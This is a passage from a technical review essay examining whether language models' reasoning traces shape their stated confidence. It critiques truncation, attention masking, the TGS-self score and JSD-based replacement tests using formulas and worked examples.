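Every figure improved, and so did the Brier score in all six cases. Better answers don't explain this, at least not generally, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on NonambigQA was three percentage points lower with the examples than without. The most striking case is GLM-4. With three examples in its prompt, it matched the TriviaQA ECE of GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from the same family, and had a considerably lower ECE on NonambigQA (0.126 against 0.209).

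The starting values come from a version of the test in which the model reasons about the question in one turn and about its confidence in a second. This version gives all three models worse scores on nearly every measure than the single-turn version used in the main comparison, but it is probably the right match for the condition with examples. Even against the single-turn scores, 17 of the 18 improvements remain. The exception is the AUROC of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on NonambigQA, which was 0.720 in a single turn and 0.696 with the examples.

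This test avoids two of the ablation's problems. GPT-4.1 does not edit the trace, so it cannot introduce outside knowledge about the particular question. Each model also wrote its own reasoning from start to finish, so no later sentence refers to something an editor has cut. The test measures what the previous section called a total effect, and that effect is large.

But it can't show which part of the trace is responsible. The three examples consider alternatives and backtrack, but they also hedge, admit ignorance, and use several times as many words as a linear trace needs. A model that imitates them will pick up all of these together. Yoon and colleagues didn't try examples of the same length that hedge but never consider an alternative, or examples that consider alternatives without hedging. Either would help to separate the effects of these features.

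The abstract of the published version nonetheless describes the test as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". That is fair if the alternative explanation is reasoning training, since a few examples of the slow-thinking style can evidently be enough for a model without that training to state better calibrated confidence. But the test can't show which ingredient of slow thinking matters, because it varies them all together.

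The best evidence on that narrower question is still the comparison between hedge-free and linear traces, which covers one model and two sets of trivia questions. It gives good reason to think that something in the detours keeps R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from being overconfident and helps its stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The three removals can't show whether that something is the act of reconsidering, the counter-evidence that reconsidering leaves in the trace, or partly just the extra text.

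## Stopping the trace early and making it longer

Using an editor such as GPT-4.1 to change a trace can introduce the editor's own wording and knowledge. Truncating the trace avoids this because the remaining text is all the model's own. Experimenters can also make a model reason for longer than it otherwise would. Both methods show how stated confidence changes with the amount of reasoning, but the published results appear to conflict.

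### Eleven cuts

Yoon and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on a single trace, about the Athenian reformer. They stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after every token and had it give an answer and a confidence. The answer was Cleisthenes every time, so it can't explain the changes in confidence. Confidence rose when the trace stated that Cleisthenes created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles, rose again when it ruled him out, and was highest near the end, after a last check. This is only one trace, though, and the researchers presumably chose it because it illustrates the point well.

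To test for a general pattern, they made eleven versions of every trace, containing the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens. After each cut they added the marker that closes a reasoning model's thinking, followed by "Answer:". Non-reasoning models have no such marker, so they got only "Answer:". The model then gave an answer and a confidence, and the researchers calculated ECE, the Brier score and AUROC over all the questions at that cut. This gives eleven values of each measure, $m_0$ to $m_{10}$, to which they fitted a straight line. Its slope is

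$$\beta = \frac{1}{110}\sum_{k=0}^{10}(k-5)\,m_k$$

They used only factual questions, from TriviaQA and NonambigQA. A model stopped a tenth of the way through an algebra problem usually doesn't have the answer yet, so its accuracy rises with each later cut, which also changes the calibration measures. Reasoning adds little to recall, so accuracy on factual questions should stay nearly flat.

| Model family | AUROC slope on NonambigQA: non-reasoning | AUROC slope on NonambigQA: reasoning | Accuracy slope on TriviaQA: non-reasoning | Accuracy slope on TriviaQA: reasoning |
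|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (R1-Distill) | +0.003 | +0.010 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| GLM | +0.003 | +0.022 | +0.007 | +0.009 |
| EXAONE | −0.001 | +0.024 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.003 | +0.004 |

These slopes appear to be changes per tenth of the trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a slope of 0.010 would add up to 0.10 over the full trace. This matches the ablation, where its AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.10 higher with the trace (minus the confidence passage) than with no trace. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell by 0.007 per tenth, while its non-reasoning counterpart's rose by 0.004.

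Yoon and colleagues report statistically significant improvement for the reasoning models on every measure except Qwen3's ECE. Most of the non-reasoning models' trends were not significant, and some of the significant ones were toward worse scores. On NonambigQA, the non-reasoning models whose curves they plot had their best Brier score before writing any reasoning.

Accuracy rises more over the trace than the design allows. GLM-Z1's slope of 0.009 on TriviaQA means that it gained about nine percentage points of accuracy over the whole trace. If an overconfident model gains nine points of accuracy and never changes its confidence, its ECE falls by about nine points. The AUROC slopes are therefore better evidence than the ECE slopes, since AUROC doesn't improve merely because more answers are right.

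I would also be careful with the paper's description of the improvement as steady and gradual, because a significant slope doesn't establish that. If AUROC were 0.65 at the first five cuts and 0.75 at all later ones, the fitted slope would be +0.014 and the usual test would give a p-value below 0.001, even though the improvement happened in a single step. A plot would show such a jump, and the plotted Brier scores for the reasoning models do trend downwards. But those curves average over 1,000 questions, so they would look smooth even if confidence jumped once in every trace, at a different place each time.

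The cut itself may also affect the result. A truncated trace can end mid-sentence, perhaps after the model has raised an alternative but before it has dismissed it. The model wouldn't normally state its confidence at that point, so the confidence measured there may reflect its response to the interruption more than what it had concluded so far.

### Adding "Wait"

Yoon and colleagues tested whether calibration would keep improving if the trace continued past its usual end. They used budget forcing, which appends "Wait," to a finished trace so that the model carries on reasoning. Several rounds of this did not reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA, so they conclude that the quality of slow thinking matters more than the quantity.

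That is a reasonable reading, but the two experiments cover different ranges. Truncation removes text the model chose to write, while adding "Wait," makes it continue after it would have stopped. On a trivia question, a model that has already gone through the candidates it can remember may only repeat itself. The result is a good reason not to extend the truncation curve beyond 100%, but it gives little evidence about whether length matters before that point.

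### DeepSeek under growing budgets

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) approaches the question through a different measure of uncertainty, semantic entropy. To compute it, a researcher samples many answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $p(g)$ is the share of answers in group $g$,

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\,\ln p(g)$$

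Suppose a model answers the question about the council of 500 ten times. If nine answers name Cleisthenes in various wordings and one names Pericles, the entropy is 0.33. If five name Cleisthenes, three Solon and two Pericles, it is 1.03. Grouping the answers by meaning keeps "Cleisthenes" and "It was Cleisthenes of Athens" from counting as disagreement, and calculating the entropy doesn't require the model to assess itself.

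The researchers used the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the same model that Yoon and colleagues ablated. When it answered and then stated its confidence without a long trace, it was regularly overconfident, while semantic entropy remained a reliable indicator of its errors. They suspected that the comparison was unfair, because measuring semantic entropy uses many tokens to explore what the model might answer, whereas the model had to state its confidence almost immediately. A long trace could explore possible answers in a similar way within a single response, by mentioning Solon and Pericles as well as Cleisthenes.

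As DeepSeek's budget of reasoning tokens grew, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, little better than chance, to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens, and then to 0.88. The test used only 270 questions, but the first rise is far too large to be noise. If about half the answers were right, the standard error of each AUROC would be between 0.02 and 0.04. The second rise is less certain.

This agrees with the truncation curves, but it comes from the same model, so it is not independent evidence that other models behave the same way. The rise above 0.80 also need not conflict with the "Wait," result, because adding "Wait," only extends the reasoning after the model had already finished.

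### A second model reads the trace

The same researchers then gave DeepSeek's traces to a separate reader model and had it estimate the confidence from the text. The reader's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. With 270 questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A reader has no access to DeepSeek's activations, so nearly all the useful information DeepSeek had about its own reliability must have been available in the trace. Some of the reader's success may also have come from its own knowledge of the answers, and giving it only the question and the answer would show how much. *Read Your Own Mind* suggests that the stated confidence may be little more than a summary of the alternatives raised during the reasoning.

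But the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.57, so the reader was about as good as DeepSeek overall but didn't give the same confidence to the same answers. Two raters who are both good at spotting right answers will have somewhat correlated scores. If half the answers were right and the scores followed normal distributions, two raters this good with nothing else in common would correlate at about 0.34. The observed correlation is clearly higher, which suggests that the reader and DeepSeek responded to some of the same things. But it is low enough that DeepSeek could also have used something the reader didn't.

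Above all, the reader test can't show that DeepSeek used the trace. Suppose DeepSeek set its confidence from the question alone and was also more likely to list alternatives when a question was hard. The trace and the stated confidence would then reflect the same uncertainty, and the reader would do just as well even though the trace had no effect on the confidence.

The budget experiment makes that explanation less likely, since a judgement based on the question alone should not improve so much with more reasoning. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because more reasoning can also change the answers, and therefore which questions are marked correct. A direct test has to stop DeepSeek from reading its own trace. The next section covers this approach.

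### When more reasoning brings more overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, where they write in the abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100.

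In the body of the paper, however, they report that deeper reasoning on average brought higher accuracy and better calibration. What happened depended on the questions:

| Questions | Accuracy from low to high effort | ECE from low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | up 10.8% | down 5.5% |
| StrategyQA (questions with implicit steps) | about the same | about the same |
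| SimpleQA (short, hard factual questions) | up slightly | up by much more |

If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, ECE was average confidence minus accuracy. In that case, average confidence rose by about 5.3 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more.

Reasoning lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's confidence, whereas extra effort seems to have raised that of Claude and o3-mini. On the same assumption about overconfidence, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average confidence on NonambigQA was about 0.82 with no trace, compared with the earlier estimate of at most 0.68 with one. The studies therefore differ in the direction of the effect, and the choice of calibration measure can't explain that difference.

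The abstract's claim rests partly on a separate analysis of questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on them is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so both models stated higher average confidence in answers that stayed wrong.

This result may be less worrying than it sounds, because a model's confidence in its wrong answers can rise while it stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model can't distinguish easy from hard among 100 questions, so it states the same confidence for all of them. At low effort it gets 60 right and states 0.60 for each, and at high effort it gets 71 right and states 0.71 for each. Its average confidence should rise because its accuracy did, but that also raises its confidence in the answers that stayed wrong by 11 points, since it can't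 tell them apart from the right ones. Testing whether its confidence had become less informative would require comparing right and wrong answers, as AUROC does. Mei and colleagues measured only ECE and the largest calibration gap in any single bin.

The SimpleQA result is harder to dismiss because ECE rose even though accuracy barely improved. SimpleQA's questions are factual, like those Yoon and colleagues used, so whether a question is factual doesn't by itself explain whether reasoning helps or hurts calibration.

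One difference is the difficulty of the questions. SimpleQA includes only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, and all four reasoning models that Mei and colleagues evaluated got less than 40% right. In their example, the question is when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The model can't recall the date, so it infers 1961 from rough biographical facts and states 75% confidence. The right answer is 1969. A longer trace gives a model more chances to detect a conflict if it has the fact in memory, but may just produce a more convincing story if it doesn't. I think this is the most plausible explanation for the disagreement, but nobody has tested it by running the same models on both kinds of question.

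The starting point probably matters too. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning, as did the DeepSeek test, whereas low effort on Claude or o3-mini already includes some. If most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred tokens, as DeepSeek's results suggest, then the studies measured different parts of the same curve. Adding "Wait," did not improve calibration, which also fits this explanation.

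The confidence readout is another possible cause. The models that Mei and colleagues studied mostly stated numbers between 85 and 100, and for Gemini the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five benchmarks was −1. If a model's confidence is nearly constant, its ECE goes down whenever accuracy goes up, whatever role the trace plays. Yoon and colleagues used verbal grades with ranges, and found far worse ECE when they asked for a bare probability.

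*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng et al., 2025) compared models with different training instead of traces of different lengths, and its results also varied by task. In reasoning-heavy settings, stated confidence improved after training on reasoning traces and improved again after reinforcement learning. On factual benchmarks, however, reasoning models were much less willing to answer "I don't know". This fits the pattern on SimpleQA better than the one on TriviaQA, although declining to answer is a different measure from a stated probability, and the two need not change together.

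### Asking the model to check its own trace

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve its confidence by examining its reasoning. In a new session, they gave the model the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model could not change the answer. This is similar to the reader test for DeepSeek, except that each model reads its own reasoning.

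They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to find flaws, and the same flaw-finding prompt with the original confidence left out. On average over three difficult benchmarks, the neutral prompt slightly worsened ECE, while both flaw-finding prompts improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

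In one example, o3-mini gave a wrong answer to a chemistry question with 95% confidence. When it reread its reasoning, its stated confidence was 95% under the neutral prompt, 75% when asked to find flaws, and 80% when asked to find flaws without seeing its earlier confidence. Claude also answered the question wrong, with 90% confidence, and its stated confidence rose to 95% under all three prompts.

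The text that o3-mini reread was the same apart from the earlier rating, so an instruction alone could move its confidence by 20 points. This makes the improvement in ECE ambiguous. A request for flaws may help a model find real errors, or it may lower its confidence in everything, which also reduces ECE when the model is overconfident. The prompt without the earlier confidence worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where accuracy was higher, as expected if part of the effect were a general lowering of confidence. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations here too.

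The trace that o3-mini read may also have been incomplete. OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning, so the researchers told models of this kind to include a reasoning trace in their response. An explanation written for the reader may leave out the hesitations and abandoned attempts that would have been most useful for judging the answer.

### A cut changes length as well as content

Length could explain part of the effect here, as it could for the linear rewrites, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic et al., 2025) found that trace length predicts correctness about as well as stated confidence does. Longer traces were still associated with more wrong answers after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty. The paper also found that reasoning training changes how length relates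 to accuracy.

Cutting traces by percentage preserves their relative length. If one trace has 200 tokens and another has 1,000, a cut at 30% leaves 60 tokens of one and 300 of the other. Because the cut point depends on the length of the finished trace, the longer stub is already a sign that the model will struggle, even though the model might not have written anything to suggest it yet. This sign is present at every cut except 0%, and the difference in tokens grows with each later cut. Some of the rise in AUROC could therefore come from length, if the model attends to it.

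Cutting every trace after the same number of tokens would mostly remove the hint, except in traces that end before the cut, where the model would see that the reasoning had reached a conclusion. A fixed reasoning budget has the same advantage if the model uses all of it, so length is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's improvement than for the slopes of Yoon and colleagues.

### Positions, not kinds of content

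Even with length controlled, a truncation curve shows how much confidence changes as more of the trace is included, but not which kind of content causes the change. The last tenth of a typical trace, for instance, may add a check, two hedges, the model's assessment of its own certainty and the final answer all at once.

The sequence of passages also affects which one gets the credit. In the trace about the Order of the Elephant, the model twice remembers hearing of the order in a Danish context. Suppose that either memory would be enough to raise its confidence from 0.65 to 0.85, and that the second adds nothing to the first. With truncation, the earlier passage would get credit for all 20 points and the later one for none. If the model had written the same two passages in the opposite sequence, the credit would be reversed. Deleting one memory at a time would credit neither, because the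 remaining one would keep confidence at 0.85.

Labelling the passages and averaging over many traces only partly separates the effect of content from the effect of position. Candidate answers tend to come early, objections in the middle and conclusions last, so an average gain for "objections" is also an average gain for the middle of the trace. To separate the two, an experimenter has to compare different content at the same position, or place the cuts around particular words, as later experiments on expressions of doubt do.

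## Hiding the trace while the model states its confidence

The reader test did not show whether DeepSeek used its own trace. A more direct test is to stop a model from reading its trace while it states its confidence. Yang and colleagues did this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They concluded that these models' confidence is largely independent of the trace, and that training for better calibration can make it even more independent.

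### Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration

The base model is Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model that Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Yang and colleagues used the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B).

Calibration training adjusts a model so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, did this to Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning: the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They used 12,000 visual reasoning questions and eight responses to each. The trained model, also called VL-Calibration, describes the image, reasons about it and gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for its reading of the image and one for its reasoning. If we rescale these to $v$ and $r$ between 0 and 1, its overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

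$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

Scores of 8 and 10 give 0.89, but 1 and 10 give only 0.18, so one low score is enough to pull the total down. The reward for a response was

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4(v - s)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is an estimate of how certain the model was about its description of the image, calculated from its token probabilities. The middle term is a Brier penalty. It gives the model a reason to consult its trace, but only if the trace contains information about correctness that the model can't get from the image, the question and the answer.

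### Hiding tokens instead of deleting them

A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention. At each position, it gives every earlier position a weight and takes in information in proportion to those weights. Attention masking sets some of these weights to zero. The masked tokens are still in the input, but the model can't attend to them from the positions where the mask applies.

Deleting the tokens would be simpler, but it would also shift everything after them. Removing a 300-token trace would move the confidence statement 300 positions closer to the question, and because models use positional information, that shift alone might affect the confidence. Masking keeps every token in place, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes masking a sentence as the white-box version of an edit and removing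 the sentence as the black-box version.

Yang and colleagues had each model write a trace and an answer. They then hid 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace's tokens from all later positions, left the answer visible, and had the model state its confidence. They chose the hidden tokens at random, but a token hidden at one ratio stayed hidden at every higher ratio, so each step up only removed information. For the three partial ratios, they averaged over three random selections.

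The readout was the expected confidence μ, the probability-weighted average of all the scores the model might have given. For VL-Calibration, it was the harmonic mean of the μ values for the two scores.

As described, this readout counts scores of 10 twice. The score 10 takes two tokens, so Yang and colleagues calculate its probability as the probability of "1" times the probability that "0" follows. For the score 1, they use the full probability of "1", which already includes the cases in which a "0" follows. A model certain to write 10 would therefore have half its weight on 1 and half on 10, for a μ of 0.55, whereas a model certain to write 9 would get 0.90. They call the readout "corrected", so their code may well handle this properly. If it doesn't, a move from 9 to 10 would look like a large fall in confidence, and the small differences reported below could have the wrong sign.

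### Confidence falls, then rises again

As the hidden share of the trace grew from 0% to 75%, average confidence fell modestly, then rose again at 100%. The same rise appeared at both model sizes and in models trained with two other calibration methods, ConfTuner and RLCR. VL-Calibration's curve was flatter than the base model's.

Yang and colleagues argue that a model which evaluated its reasoning would steadily lose confidence as it lost access to it. They write that removing the reasoning completely instead returns confidence to its original level or higher. That fits VL-Calibration, but the base models recovered only partly, and their average confidence with the trace fully hidden was still 0.043 (4B) and 0.079 (8B) lower than with it visible.

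The modest fall up to 75% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the partial masks may hide little of the trace's information. The mask applies only to positions after the trace. Inside the trace, each token could still attend to all the earlier ones, so a visible token may carry information from many hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues found this kind of overlap in Magistral, a text-only reasoning model. They could predict its stated confidence from its activations at many points in the trace, and best at the last token. If a random quarter of the tokens stays visible, the chance that at least one of the last ten remains visible is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%. Hiding three quarters of the tokens may therefore hide very little of what the model had concluded. To prevent this, an experimenter would also have to block attention among the trace's tokens, as *Reasoning or Fluency?* does between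 the steps of a trace in a study of probability-based confidence.

The rise in confidence at 100% may have a cause unrelated to whether the model normally uses its trace. With 75% of the tokens hidden at random, the model receives fragments of words and numbers, which it would rarely have seen in training. With the whole trace hidden, it receives a question and an answer with nothing legible between them, which is closer to ordinary text. Confidence may therefore dip in the middle of the curve because the input is damaged, and recover once no fragments remain.

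It is unclear how much damage masking does. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) hid one sentence at a time from the rest of a mathematical trace and measured how the later sentences changed. They state that their method assumes masking doesn't make the model behave abnormally, and they checked the results against a second method, in which the model rewrites the trace from a given sentence. The two methods' results were positively correlated on 19 of 20 traces, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Hiding one sentence out of about 144 also removes far less of the trace than hiding a random 75% of all tokens. Hiding whole sentences until 75% of tokens are masked would show whether the dip comes from the fragments that random masking leaves.

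### The score for reading one's own trace

Yang and colleagues turned the two ends of the curve into a score called TGS-self, short for Trajectory-Grounding Score. It is the mean confidence with the trace visible minus the mean confidence with the trace fully hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl(\mu_i^{\text{visible}} - \mu_i^{\text{hidden}}\bigr)$$

They interpret a positive score as the model relying on its trace, a score near zero as the model not relying on it, and a negative score as "anti-grounding". The results below are averages over ten sets of visual questions, most of them mathematical.

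| | Base 4B | VL-Calibration 4B | Base 8B | VL-Calibration 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| 95% interval | 0.033 to 0.053 | −0.037 to 0.013 | 0.065 to 0.095 | −0.029 to −0.005 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.322 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |

Both base models had TGS-self scores above zero on all ten sets, giving p = 0.002, the smallest value the test can give with ten sets. After calibration training, the 4B model's average is compatible with zero, and the 8B model's interval lies just below zero. The training made stated confidence far more accurate by ECE and AUROC, while TGS-self fell from slightly positive to about zero.

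The two halves of the table come from different experiments. Yang and colleagues copied the ECE and AUROC figures from Xiao and colleagues, and some of the figures for the base models look wrong. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the 4B base model has an accuracy of 0.514 and an ECE of 0.773. That ECE is too high for a model that is overconfident at every score, whose maximum would be 1 − 0.514 = 0.486. It is also too high if the model's confidence is unrelated to correctness, as the AUROC of 0.504 suggests. In another comparison, Yang and colleagues give the 8B base model an ECE of 0.275 instead of 0.402. Calibration training very probably helped, but the improvement may be smaller than the table implies.

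### Why a score of zero doesn't show that the trace is ignored

TGS-self compares two averages, and averages can agree when the individual confidences don't. This is a particular problem for well-calibrated models. If a model is calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy. Hiding the trace doesn't change the answers, so accuracy is the same number $p$ in both conditions. If the model is calibrated in both, then

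$$\text{TGS-self} = p - p = 0$$

however heavily it relies on the trace.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Without its trace, it can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so it states 0.6 every time. With its trace, it states 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it got 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it got 15 right.

| | Trace hidden | Trace visible |
|---|---|---|
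| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

All of this model's information about which answers are right comes from its trace. Reading the trace changes its confidence by 30 points on every question, but its TGS-self is exactly zero.

The same reasoning applies to models that aren't calibrated. Subtracting the accuracy from both mean confidences leaves TGS-self unchanged, so the score is always the model's average overconfidence with the trace minus its average overconfidence without it. For an overconfident model, like the base versions of Qwen3-VL, a positive score means that reading the trace made its overconfidence worse on average, yet Yang and colleagues count this as better grounding.

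A negative score can likewise be a good sign. In the ablation by Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was on average about 14 points less confident on NonambigQA with a trace than without one. This corresponds to a TGS-self of about −0.14, far lower than any average in the table, though the comparison is rough because the model generated a new answer each time. The model would be strongly anti-grounded by Yang and colleagues' definition, even though its trace improved both its ECE and its AUROC.

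It is uncertain whether cancellation explains VL-Calibration's scores. Xiao and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence only when the model could read its trace, so the model may not be well calibrated when the trace is hidden, and Yang and colleagues report no ECE for the masked condition. Even with the trace visible, the 4B model has an ECE of 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, so the exact version of the argument doesn't hold on every benchmark.

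But the published results show some cancellation. For the 4B calibrated model, TGS-self was −0.081 on MathVision, a set of competition problems, and +0.067 on A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about photographs. The absolute values of the ten scores average 0.034, not much less than the base model's 0.043. Part of that spread must be sampling noise. Still, the trace lowered confidence on MathVision, where the model gets 48% right, and raised it on A-OKVQA, where it gets 88% right, as a useful trace would. But on MMMU-Pro the trace raised confidence by 0.040, although the model gets only 46% right. Opposite effects could also cancel between questions within a set, and we can't tell from the averages how often that happens.

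### Measuring the change question by question

The obvious repair is to take the size of the change on each question before averaging:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl|\mu_i^{\text{visible}} - \mu_i^{\text{hidden}}\bigr|$$

In the example above, D is 0.30. Changes in opposite directions can't cancel in D, but any disturbance will push it above zero, even one unrelated to the reasoning. D therefore needs a comparison condition in which the experimenter hides the same number of tokens of irrelevant text.

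D shows whether confidence depends on the trace, but not whether the dependence is useful. To measure usefulness, an experimenter can calculate AUROC or the Brier score in both conditions and take the difference. In the example, the trace raises AUROC by 0.31 and improves the Brier score by 0.09. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(C)$$

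where $\text{Var}(C)$ is the variance of its confidence. If the model is calibrated in both conditions, the improvement in the Brier score is the increase in variance. This is why a difference of means misses it. A calibrated model benefits from its trace by spreading its confidence out around the same average.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that masking random trace tokens on mathematics questions made answer-token likelihood substantially worse at ranking answers by reliability.

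Yang and colleagues have the masked confidences for their own models and know which answers were right, so they could calculate these differences without rerunning anything. VL-Calibration's AUROC is about 0.76 with its trace visible. If it stayed about the same with the trace hidden, it would be hard to argue that the trace contributes anything useful to the stated confidence. A fall towards 0.5 would mean that the model had been relying on its trace, despite a TGS-self near zero.

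### A possible way around the mask

Hiding the trace doesn't help if the model can get the same information elsewhere. The image and the question come before the trace, so they can't contain anything from it. But the model wrote its answer with the trace visible, so its internal state at the answer tokens may contain much more about the reasoning than the answer's text, such as the letter "B", does.

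It is unclear from Yang and colleagues' appendix whether this route was open. They write that no token after the end of the trace can attend to the hidden tokens. That would include the answer tokens, so the model would process "B" again without access to the reasoning, and the route would be closed. But in the same sentence they add, in brackets, that they mean the tokens that generate the confidence. If the mask covered only those, the answer tokens kept the state they had when the model could read the trace, and the model could use that state when it gave its score.

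Work on text-only models suggests that this route could matter. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B collects information about confidence from the answer tokens and stores it at the token just after the answer, before the request for a rating. They then blocked attention to the question and answer from the final position, where the model produces its rating. This changed no more ratings than a control condition did (about 10%), because the model had already stored the information it needed.

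Kumaran and colleagues' experiments also show that masking can miss a real pathway. Blocking the final position from reading the storage token had no effect with the full prompt, which puts more than a hundred tokens between the two. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed up to 21% of ratings. They presume that the information reached the final position by other routes in the longer prompt, and they advise caution about null results from this method. If Yang and colleagues left the answer tokens' access to the trace intact, a TGS-self near zero would show only that the model doesn't read the trace directly when it writes the score.

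VL-Calibration prompts the model to write an analysis of its confidence after the answer and before the scores. If the model writes this analysis while the trace is visible, the analysis could repeat the trace's doubts, and the model could still use them when the whole trace is masked. In the examples that Xiao and colleagues print, however, the model skips the analysis and gives its scores before the answer. If it usually does this, there is no analysis to leak the doubts, but a readout that puts the answer first elicits confidence in an order that may be unfamiliar to the model.

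### What still counts against the trace

The base models' small scores are the best evidence in this experiment that the trace has little influence. These models are overconfident, so calibration doesn't force their two averages to be equal. The difference was still below 0.1 on eight of ten sets for the 8B model and on all ten for the 4B model. A third base model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 0.046, though its language component comes from the same Qwen3 family.

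High confidence also limits how much rises and falls can cancel out. On DynaMath, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, Xiao and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.926 for the 4B base model, and its TGS-self there is 0.042. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the rises from hiding the trace can average at most 0.074 over all the questions. The falls can then average at most 0.116, and the change in either direction at most 0.19 per question. This limit is rough because the two papers used different readouts. The same calculation for VL-Calibration, which averages 0.834, allows a change of up to 0.33 per question, so its near-zero score rules out much less.

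Even if fragments explain the dip, the curve shows that the models could state roughly their usual average confidence with no access to the written reasoning. A typical level of confidence alone therefore gives no reason to infer that the model consulted its trace. The curve also rules out the simple view that each part of the trace adds its own share of confidence.

Besides TGS-self, the same paper's replacement tests and its cuts around expressions of doubt also support the argument for trace independence. Both compare confidence item by item, so opposite changes can't cancel out.

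In another test relevant to what calibration training changed, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath problems and had the models answer anyway. The base model's average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698, and VL-Calibration's from 0.834 to 0.218. The trained model's confidence clearly depends on whether it has the evidence it needs. But the model wrote a new trace each time, so it could have lowered its confidence because it had written there that the image was missing, or in direct response to the input having no image. Hiding the new trace while the model states its confidence would separate these explanations. If confidence stayed near 0.2, the model would not have needed to read about the missing image in its own reasoning to lower its confidence.

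## Replacing the reasoning or the answer with another version

When an experimenter hides a trace, the model is left with fragments or nothing, so its confidence may change because the input is damaged. Replacement avoids this problem. The experimenter swaps one component for another complete version, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's confidence under each version.

If a model evaluates its reasoning, replacing that reasoning with a version that contains a mistake should lower its confidence, but replacing it with different, equally good steps to the same answer should leave its confidence about the same. Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration models. They divided each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer, and replaced one part at a time.

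### Measuring the difference between two confidence distributions

For their first test, they compared the model's probabilities for all eleven scores, from 0 to 10. Their measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions after the two versions and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

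With natural logarithms, the maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693), which occurs when two distributions have no score in common. Yang and colleagues give the maximum as 1, but their highest values are about 0.7, so they probably used natural logarithms too.

Suppose that after one version the model gives probability 0.7 to the score 9 and 0.3 to the score 5, and after the other version it gives 0.3 to 9 and 0.7 to 5. $M$ is then 0.5 for each score, both halves of the formula are equal, and

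$$\text{JSD} = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.2355 - 0.1532 = 0.082$$

Yang and colleagues treat a divergence of 0.1 or less as near zero, so they would count this pair as showing trace independence. But the expected confidence μ is 0.78 after one version and 0.62 after the other. JSD does not depend on how far apart the scores are. If the two scores were 10 and 0 instead of 9 and 5, the divergence would be the same, but μ would differ by 0.40. A model that moves all its probability from 9 to 8 reaches the maximum divergence, although μ falls by only 0.10.

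The threshold comes from earlier work, including a study of fairness algorithms, and Yang and colleagues give no separate reason for using it with confidence scores. A high share of pairs below 0.1 therefore doesn't rule out large changes in confidence.

### Replacing sound reasoning with other sound reasoning

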